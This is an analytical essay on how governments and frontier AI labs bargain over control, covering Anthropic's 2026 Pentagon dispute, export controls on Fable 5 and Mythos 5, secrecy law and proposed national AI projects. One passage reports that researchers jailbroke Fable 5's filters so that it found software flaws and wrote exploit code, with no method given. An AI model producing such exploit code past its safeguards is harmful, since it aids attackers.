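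Suppose a deal between a ministry and a lab is worth 100 in total. Without it, the ministry could get 60 from another supplier, and the lab could earn 30 by using the same engineers and chips for other customers. The deal therefore adds 10, and if the two sides split that equally, the ministry gets 65 and the lab 35. If there were no rival labs and the ministry's alternative fell to 10, the deal would add 60, and an equal split would give the ministry 40 and the lab 60.

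The ministry's share is (100 + the ministry's alternative − the lab's alternative) / 2. A threat therefore raises the ministry's share only if carrying it out would hurt the lab more than the ministry.

| Case | Ministry's alternative | Lab's alternative | Ministry gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Rival labs vanish | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Ministry can cut off some of the lab's other business | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
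| The cut-off would also hurt the ministry by 20 | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Lab finds better private customers | 60 | 45 | 60, no deal | 45, no deal |

The ministry has a better alternative to a deal with the lab when rival models improve, when it keeps its own experts, or when the law lets it take what it wants. The lab's alternative depends on private customers, investors and access to chips.

The total value of a deal can change too. Suppose the lab would lose 15 in staff and trust by dropping a usage restriction, while the ministry would lose only 5 by keeping it. A deal without the restriction is worth 85, less than the 90 the two sides have separately, so they would part. A deal that keeps it is worth 95 and leaves both better off. But this assumes the two sides can trade the restriction for money. The Pentagon regarded Anthropic's limits as a challenge to its authority, which a discount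 would not settle.

Another weakness, which Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky pointed out in 1986, is that a threat to leave means little if leaving is worse than staying. If both sides are equally patient and earn nothing while they argue, they split the 100 equally unless one of them could get more than 50 elsewhere. A ministry with an alternative of 60 then gets 60, but the ministry gains nothing by cutting the lab's alternative from 30 to 10, because the lab was never going to leave for 30. Under these assumptions, how well each side can live with a long dispute matters most. In 2026 the Pentagon kept using Claude for months after the talks failed, and Anthropic's sales to other customers kept growing, so neither was desperate to settle.

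### What the law lets the government compel

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The act lets the president make a company accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them ahead of other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the act can force Anthropic to comply depends on what the government demands, and that the act's ambiguities help both sides.

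Ordering Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before other customers would be an ordinary use of the act. An order to supply the same Claude model without the contract limits is harder to judge. The government could argue that only the contract changes. Anthropic could reply that its terms are part of what it sells, and that federal rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The Commerce Department can override that right. Anthropic could not see or block what the Pentagon did with Claude, so the order would mainly have protected officials and contractors from claims that they had broken the licence.

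The government would have most trouble defending an order to train a new model that no longer refuses certain tasks, because the rules under the Defense Production Act let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The government could cite its 2020 order that General Motors build ventilators, though the carmaker was already preparing to do so. Anthropic could also argue, as Apple did in 2016, that code is speech and the government may not compel it. The act excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use it to stop the company's engineers from resigning. The maximum fine for wilfully disobeying an order is $10,000, which is negligible for a frontier lab, but the offence also carries up to a year in prison.

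Exclusion from procurement has narrower legal effects than Hegseth claimed when he told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon, and they are also Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*). If they had obeyed his instruction literally, Anthropic could have lost much of the computing power it needs to train and run its models. The threat had no legal basis, but it was probably the most dangerous one the company faced that year. Anthropic's chief executive told customers that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

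Export controls worked much faster. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to Weiss Ratings' investor newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose Canadian developers relied on Fable, sued in federal court, arguing that no export classification covers models accessed over the internet. Such a challenge is hard to win because Congress has exempted export decisions from much of the usual court review of agencies. But an export order can only stop a company from supplying something, and this one also took Mythos away from some of the NSA's own analysts.

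The federal government has less direct control over electricity and building permits, because states, local authorities and utilities make most of those decisions. It can speed up or delay federal environmental reviews and offer federal land for data centers. Anthropic rents computing power from companies that serve many others, so blocking a data center would also hurt its owner and the owner's other customers, possibly including the Pentagon.

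The government's most drastic option is to take the company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the Constitution lets the government take patents, copyrights and company stock as well as land if it pays "just compensation". In his simplest example, the government pays $200 million to take control of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each, though shareholders could go to court for a higher price. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when he wrote, but the government might not need to buy every share. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. Taking only that class might cost much less, though a court would have to decide what control is worth.

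The president could not take over a lab alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Congress would therefore probably have to pass a law and provide the money, which would give the lab's investors and staff months to react.

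### What a lab can hold back

A lab can refuse the state's demands, as Anthropic did on the evening of Hegseth's announcement, when it declared that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that publicly committing to a position that is hard to abandon can win concessions, because the other side must then give way or lose the deal. The tactic fails when both sides use it. Hegseth had written that the Pentagon's position "will never waver" and that his decision was final. Five days later Under Secretary Michael thought a contract was very close, but by then either side would have had to back down in public to sign it.

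Threatening to leave gives a lab in Anthropic's position less leverage than it seems. Anthropic could not switch off the Claude models already on the Pentagon's systems, and President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out. Nobody tested Trump's threat, because Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

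A lab also makes choices in training that a customer may never discover, which gives it some power but also makes it hard to trust. The government argued in the California case that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral views, whatever the contract allowed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms. If so, the threat of punishment gave Anthropic no reason to accept them. But the Pentagon was ready to sign a contract in early March, so its lawyers may have developed the argument only for the lawsuit.

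Staff can resign, which matters because few people can train frontier models. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued in a brief that the government's measures discouraged experts from debating the risks of AI. Staff protests do not always work. OpenAI and Google signed with the Pentagon despite objections from their own employees.

The California court found that Anthropic's public criticism had provoked the government's measures against it. That criticism also gave Anthropic a constitutional claim, which a company that refused quietly would have found harder to make. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

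A lab's best source of power is probably its control of the next model. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, Hürriyet Daily News reported. A government that seized today's weights would soon have an outdated product. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model brought the White House back to talks with the company, which the president had said the government didn't need. The advantage shrinks as rivals catch up. Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download lag the best closed ones by about four months on average.

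### Anthropic's business after exclusion

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. By early May the company put its annual revenue, projected from recent sales, at about $47 billion, according to Particle News. The agreement's yearly maximum was about 0.2 percent of that. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of 2026, more than five times the agreement's maximum value.

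Sales rose quickly after the exclusion. Revenue for the first half was $16.3 billion, nearly fourteen times the figure a year earlier. Reported growth rates imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Growth slowed that quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes to stronger competition and customers' complaints about some Claude models, not to the Pentagon.

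Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus quote warnings about future losses but give no total for losses already suffered. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, the company said that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions and that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that, according to the filing, the dispute could also lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

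Anthropic has also claimed larger losses. According to Adevărul, it said exclusion cost it billions in missed business. In the California case, it had forecast a loss of "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, but only if all the government's measures stood, and the court suspended them in March. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another company's model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. The company might have grown faster without the dispute, so its sales figures are not proof that exclusion was harmless.

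A wider campaign could hurt Anthropic much more. Five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. If officials scared away one of them, the company would lose about eight times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. It has also promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whether or not it can sell what they produce.

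### Fighting a war with an excluded supplier's model

Critics can fairly question how dangerous Claude is if commanders kept relying on it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The Pentagon can answer that removing a tool during a war is also dangerous, and that accepting a known risk for six months is different from accepting it permanently.

Because of this dependence, the Pentagon made its hardest demand when it was least able to replace Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off those models. That had taken 102 days from the removal memo, and moving the rest took another 112. By October other labs' models had replaced Claude, so the Pentagon had less reason to settle and Anthropic had less to offer it.

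The Pentagon got part of what it wanted. Other labs agreed to lawful use in general, and an appeals court upheld one of the two designations. But it did not get Claude without limits, its original demand, and even its new suppliers claim to have limits. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The contract wording that OpenAI published earlier was narrower, barring its system from directing weapons only where law or policy required human control. Either the contract has changed or the July statement simplifies it.

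Anthropic kept its two limits and stayed rich, but it lost its place in the Pentagon's systems and with it any influence over how the military uses AI. It succeeded if it mainly wanted to avoid responsibility for certain uses, but achieved little if it wanted to prevent them. Freedom Bunker reported that when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not for "war activities" or anything Anthropic refused to do. His answer does not rule out other uses. He had earlier described Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government.

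### A careful developer and a promise that lasts

Suppose a government forces a lab to train a model that would be worth 100 if the work were done carefully. Officials can check only the part worth 55, because the rest depends on engineers looking for failures that nobody has asked about. If lawsuits and delays reduce that by another 15, compulsion is worth 40. A government that can buy a model worth 60 from a rival lab gains nothing from this power. If there is no rival and its alternative is worth 10, the power to compel raises that alternative to 40 and the government's share of a deal from 40 to 55. Compulsion therefore helps a government most when it depends on one lab, but that is also when resentful staff could do the most damage.

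A lab, in turn, cannot make a government keep its word. On 5 June, The News International's *Anthropic, White House mend ties as AI giant gears up for IPO* (2026) reported that relations between the company and the administration were improving. A week later, the Commerce Department issued its export order. Officials may have had good reason, since they had just heard about a way around the model's safeguards, but better relations had not protected the company.

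Even a signed contract gives a lab limited protection against a government that can change the law. A government that promises to use a model only for lawful purposes can later make more purposes lawful. A usage restriction that goes beyond the law is firmer, and courts sometimes hold the government to its promises. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate savings banks after Congress abolished favorable accounting rules that regulators had promised them. Those banks could show how much money they had lost. But if the Pentagon broke a promise not to use a model for mass surveillance, the people under surveillance would bear most of the harm, and the lab might have no financial loss to claim.

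## Can a lab sell to the public and keep state secrets?

A frontier lab makes most of its money by releasing each new model early to as many customers as it can. A state that relies on the lab may want it to hold back the model's most dangerous skills, vet its staff, keep research unpublished and guard the weights.

Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, and a government asks the lab to delay it by one month. If customers spend $600 million on the older model during that month, the delay costs the lab $400 million. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the lab would lose that much in 15 days. The June 2026 executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for that period in their release plans.

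The loss also depends on what competitors do. If every lab waits a month, customers have nothing better to switch to, but if only one waits, some of its customers leave and may not return. A lab therefore has more reason to accept a rule that also binds its competitors than to agree to a private request.

### What secrecy law can reach

Under a 2009 executive order, American officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has someone produce for it. A commercial model trained with investors' money meets none of these conditions. Classification would cover a version that a lab adapts to intercepted messages, but not the public model on which that version is based.

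A company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified material. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and investigators examine its owners and senior managers. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A newcomer's technology would advance several generations before the company could start secret work.

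Employees who handle secrets generally have to be US citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Some researchers from abroad have become citizens, but a lab that restricted its best work to citizens would still exclude many of the people who do it.

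The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor from disclosing what a patent application describes, even if the invention received no public funding. The inventor can claim compensation. The act would have little effect on a lab, which can keep a training method as a trade secret and never apply for a patent.

Since 1946 the Atomic Energy Act has treated information about making nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel as "restricted data", which is secret from the moment anyone produces it, whoever pays for the work. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence, and the government began giving cleared firms the restricted data they needed. Officials later declassified much of what reactor builders used, which helped the industry grow.

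Congress could create a similar category for AI, perhaps limited to methods of training models for cyberattacks. But nuclear engineering began in secret and had a few dozen large customers, while AI research began in public and thousands of people know how to do it. Even the nuclear law has been hard to enforce when knowledge was already spreading. In 1979 the government got a court to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

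### Secrets and shareholders

Anthropic has been a listed company since November, so it has to tell investors about anything likely to matter to them. American rules keep classified information out of company filings. A separate provision lets the head of a security agency, acting on the president's authority, excuse a company in writing from some of its duties to keep accurate books. Each exemption lasts a year unless the agency renews it. President George W. Bush delegated the power in 2006 to the director of national intelligence, a post now held by Jay Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

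Defense companies have worked under these rules for decades. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin told investors about a $950 million loss on a classified aeronautics program without describing the program. A lab could report its secret contracts in the same way, especially while government work accounts for so little of its revenue.

Secrets about the commercial product are harder to handle. Suppose an agency tells a lab in confidence that it must hold back its next model for two months. Its executives know that sales will fall short by hundreds of millions of dollars. They can warn investors about the shortfall but not explain it, and they can't sell their own shares in the meantime. If spies stole the model's weights, the attorney general could let the company delay reporting the theft for an initial 30 days.

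Clearance also affects who can supervise the company. The chair of the board needs a clearance, but a company can formally exclude other directors from classified work. The board committees that labs promised under the White House accord may be unable to examine that work unless their members get clearances. The government also wants to know about any foreign investor with 5 percent or more of a cleared company, and a listed company can't choose who buys its shares. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share, which helps here because a foreign buyer of ordinary shares gains little control.

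### Eighteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with filters that sent cybersecurity questions to an older model. Amazon researchers got past some of the filters. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Fable then identified certain software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

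Anthropic and the administration disagree about what came next. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the company had seen as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

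At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users register with little more than an email address, can disguise their location, and could pass a model's answers to a foreigner.

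Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often sent such letters about chips for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals everywhere.

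It is also uncertain whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the lab's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside export law, and that it said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as a release. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's skill by training on large numbers of its answers. The Review doubts this argument because the rule about foreigners inside the United States exempts finished software, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with enough work.

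Lutnick lifted the last of the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had left Fable unchanged but added another filter, which by Anthropic's count stopped the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of tests. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic also agreed to report malicious use and to work with the government on protocols for future models, and that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this a "fragile truce".

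Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the government's case that if officials think foreigners could obtain a cyber capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. That reasoning supports a suspension of a few days better than one of eighteen. Rozenshtein relays reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar capabilities. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claimed, hackers abroad lost very little when Fable went offline.

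A filter was enough to end the dispute, so Commerce could probably have asked for a narrower measure, such as blocking all cybersecurity requests until the filter was ready. But by Sacks's account, Anthropic had refused to act until officials forced it to. For the hypothetical model, 18 days offline would cost about $240 million, more than the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement.

The government has since tightened its control of remote computing but not of models. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers outside China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this departs from Commerce's earlier advice that renting out computing power is not an export, and the department had previously backed a bill to give it authority over remote access. The same rule deletes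 an unenforced control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Labs therefore have no written rule on weights but may still receive another letter.

### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic had chosen to limit Mythos to members of Project Glasswing, and about 200 firms had access by early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A lab can sell most of a model's capabilities this way while withholding the ones that worry the state, but only as long as users can't get past its filters.

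The government has a growing role in these decisions. Under the June order, labs and officials choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early. The order does not define the term, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. OpenAI gave the preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). An official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. These statements could both be accurate if officials control early access and leave the general release to the lab.

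The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read it were mainly large ones, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it released. Officials have good reason to hide the test questions from labs and attackers, but it is less clear why they need to hide the procedure.

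As of October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it stops labs from sharing them with foreign governments. This matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If Washington decides who may see a model, British testers need its permission as well as the lab's.

### Keeping a discovery quiet

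Governments may want to withhold a lab's research as well as its products. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography and to confine later work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this.

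On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which is meant to resist even quantum computers. Three independent researchers told NPR that the attack was completely impractical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic had shown drafts to the government before publishing.

Two days later the NSA urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, one of several weaknesses that AI companies had disclosed privately, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The next day the White House and the companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA.

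Warning people to replace a weak encryption method without revealing how to break it gives defenders time. But outside cryptographers then can't check how serious the weakness is, and the NSA also breaks codes, so it may have its own reasons to keep a flaw secret. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer, told NPR that people can trust encryption only if those with the best tools try to break it.

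Cryptographers had a similar dispute with the government in 1978, when officials imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then withdrew the order after he protested publicly. A few years later, a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send draft papers to the NSA. Anthropic's sharing of drafts resembles that compromise. But a listed company has stronger reasons than a professor to publish an impressive result, and a ministry that pays for the company's work has more ways to discourage publication.

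### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Talent | Revenue | Outside scrutiny | Allied trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate government version | Needs a small cleared staff | Little loss, since the public version stays on sale | Evaluators without clearance cannot test it | Allies may suspect that they get a weaker model |
| Walled-off classified team | Excludes most foreign researchers; members cannot publish | Takes engineers away from commercial work | Very little | Allies need secrecy agreements to see the work |
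| Staged release | Little effect unless foreign staff lose access | Losses grow with each week of delay | A few chosen firms and testers see the model early | Depends on whether allies are among the early users |
| Compensation for delay | Little effect | Taxpayers bear the loss | Depends on whether the payments are public | Allies may think Washington is buying itself a head start |

Anthropic offers the government a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, and Amazon has run a separate cloud for the CIA since 2014 without slowing its public business. The secrets on Amazon's cloud are mostly the CIA's data. A lab may instead need to keep its model's capabilities secret, and a separate government version can't hide capabilities that the public model also has.

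A walled-off team could keep such a skill secret, but its members would carry what they learned back to their commercial work. A researcher who discovers in secret that a method fails will steer colleagues away from it, even without explaining why. The team's members also could not legally take a safety concern to the press or to an evaluator such as METR. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for a government-run project, in which a representative argues an anonymous employee's case and someone has to resolve it. A lab with a classified team would need a similar channel.

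Compensating labs for delayed releases would be expensive and hard to calculate. If four labs each released three major models a year and the government delayed every release by a month, it would owe $4.8 billion a year at $400 million per delay. That is six times the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four labs. Each lab would also know its expected sales better than any official, so it could exaggerate them. A flat payment fixed in advance would avoid disputes over expected sales, but it would overpay some labs and underpay others.

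A better reason to limit such payments is that a lab should bear the cost of making a dangerous model safe, such as one that could help criminals hack into hospitals. Drug companies aren't paid for the months that regulators spend checking a medicine, although American law restores some of the patent time they lose. But if an agency delays a safe model so that it can use the model's skills before anyone else, the government benefits and ought to pay for the delay.

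## How do proposed national AI projects divide control?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because private investors own it. Several writers have proposed dividing control of frontier AI differently, some by putting the government in charge of training and others by giving companies stronger protection from the government. The United States and China also have existing arrangements. In each proposal or arrangement, control depends on who holds six powers.

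| Design | Who owns the weights? | Who decides what to train? | Who can block deployment? | Who pays? | Who can inspect? | Who prevails in a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Project" | Left open, perhaps a joint venture | A government chain of command | The government | Mostly Congress | Left open | The government |
| Soft nationalization | The labs | The labs, within growing limits | The government, case by case | Investors | Agencies, more each year | The government, where security is at stake |
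| State-run project | The government | Project leaders, if a board approves | The board or the president | Taxpayers | The board and a special inspector general | The board on safety, the president on use |
| Allied partnership | The partnership, with licensed copies abroad | Washington, after consulting partners | Washington | Allies, companies and Washington | Partners, through shared test results | Washington, though partners can leave |
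| Open global investment | A company with shareholders worldwide | The company | The company or its host government | Investors | The host government and the company's board | Neither can force the other to deploy |
| Advance purchase | The company | The company, toward an agreed product | The company, or a regulator if one exists | The government, on delivery | The buyer's testers | A court, under the contract |
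| Genesis Mission | Companies keep their own models | The Energy Department for its projects | The Energy Department, on its platform only | Agencies and companies | The Energy Department | Depends on each agreement |
| China | The company | The company, under state pressure | Regulators | Investors and state funds | Regulators and party members inside the firm | The Communist Party |

### Merging the labs, or tightening control by degrees

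Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the labs, cloud companies and government to form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would keep military uses for itself, and companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing built airliners after bombers.

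Like RAND, Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies can protect their weights from a determined foreign state. He also thinks no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that labs racing one another are under too much pressure to delay a training run when safety tests give unclear results.

A merger of the labs would stop one lab from refusing what another accepts, but the government would still depend on the few hundred people who know how to train the models. The government would also have no rival lab to turn to, which would weaken its bargaining position. Aschenbrenner compares the relationship to the one between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, a discouraging precedent given the F-35's repair problems. He does not settle which checks and balances the project should have and says hardly anyone has worked on them, though he suggests that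 the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

Other analysts expect "soft nationalization," in which the government gets most of what it wants without owning a lab. Officials would gradually add monitoring, limits on customers, staff vetting, control over chips and perhaps government shareholdings, choosing measures that seem to address the latest security concern. Buying the labs outright would be far harder because several belong to companies worth trillions of dollars. Critics reply that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would overcome the financial and legal obstacles.

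Events in 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, although his deadline has not passed. Washington has used export controls, exclusion from defense work, early access and lists of approved customers, but it has not merged any labs. The labs still compete, and investors still fund them. But the government's power grows through steps that don't require a vote in Congress. Labs also can't plan for measures they learn about at the last minute. Anthropic had ninety minutes' notice of the June export order.

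### A project that the state runs

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged lawmakers to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all intellectual work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this, but works out how it could reduce the risks.

Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board power over training and over the project's own use of its models. The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is acceptably safe. They would present one before training, after the main stage of training, before anyone in the project used the model, and before giving the model access to more systems or data. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the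 board.

Suppose the board has five members, and each has a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If they judge independently, a simple majority approves it 16 percent of the time, while requiring four votes cuts this to 3 percent. But the stricter rule also blocks more safe models. If each member has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, requiring four votes blocks it 47 percent of the time, against 16 percent with a simple majority. If the project's leaders feared losing a race with China, they would feel strong pressure to relax the rule.

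Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, junior staff could stop a training run immediately by telling one designated colleague. The idea comes from factories such as Toyota's, where any worker on the line can stop production. The longer the halt lasted, the more senior the approval it would need, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

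A single project could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore it. It would still face foreign competitors, and it would have to attract researchers who now earn far more than civil servants. The government could hire a contractor to run the project while keeping the model weights, just as a contractor runs Los Alamos while the government keeps the nuclear designs.

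The board's independence is the weak point. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three of the five from one party. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a special inspector general, who could be as easy to remove as the inspectors general Trump dismissed in January 2025.

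She limits the board to technical safety as far as possible, to avoid giving it too much power, and leaves the wider danger of concentrated power outside her paper's scope. A model could therefore pass every checkpoint and then help officials search through data on millions of Americans, and no board member would be responsible for objecting.

### Sharing the project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modelled on the program that developed the F-35. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train a model there. Members could then use it over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could hold a copy of the weights. If this pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their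 best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, so private labs would have to join or build smaller models.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, a national project first on security, and private projects first on feasibility. He expects less misuse of an allied project because officials would find it hard to make secret plans if they had to consult several governments and companies. The ranking is his own judgment, and he presents it as a contribution to an open debate.

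That protection depends on what the partners can do if they object. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions, because voting could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Partners could complain or leave. Dutch and Taiwanese companies are vital to making advanced chips, which gives their governments some leverage, but Taiwan also depends on American military support.

The F-35 program shows what can happen to a partner that falls out with Washington. Turkey helped pay for the aircraft and made hundreds of its parts. In 2019, after Turkey bought a Russian air defense system, the United States expelled it from the program and kept the jets it had ordered, even though moving the work to other suppliers cost the Pentagon several hundred million dollars. A partner in an AI project would be in a better position if it already held a copy of the weights, but it would still lose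 access to the next model.

### Shareholders and a host government

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving development with companies and inviting investors worldwide to buy shares in them, including foreign governments that compete with the United States. The host government could still block a dangerous product or halt development, but would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom calls this a "dual veto" because the company could refuse to build something and the government could forbid it.

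Wide ownership is meant to make expropriation unpopular with powerful people at home and abroad. Bostrom also considers it fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's people who live outside the United States. He accepts that poor people would own very little but thinks most realistic alternatives would give them even less.

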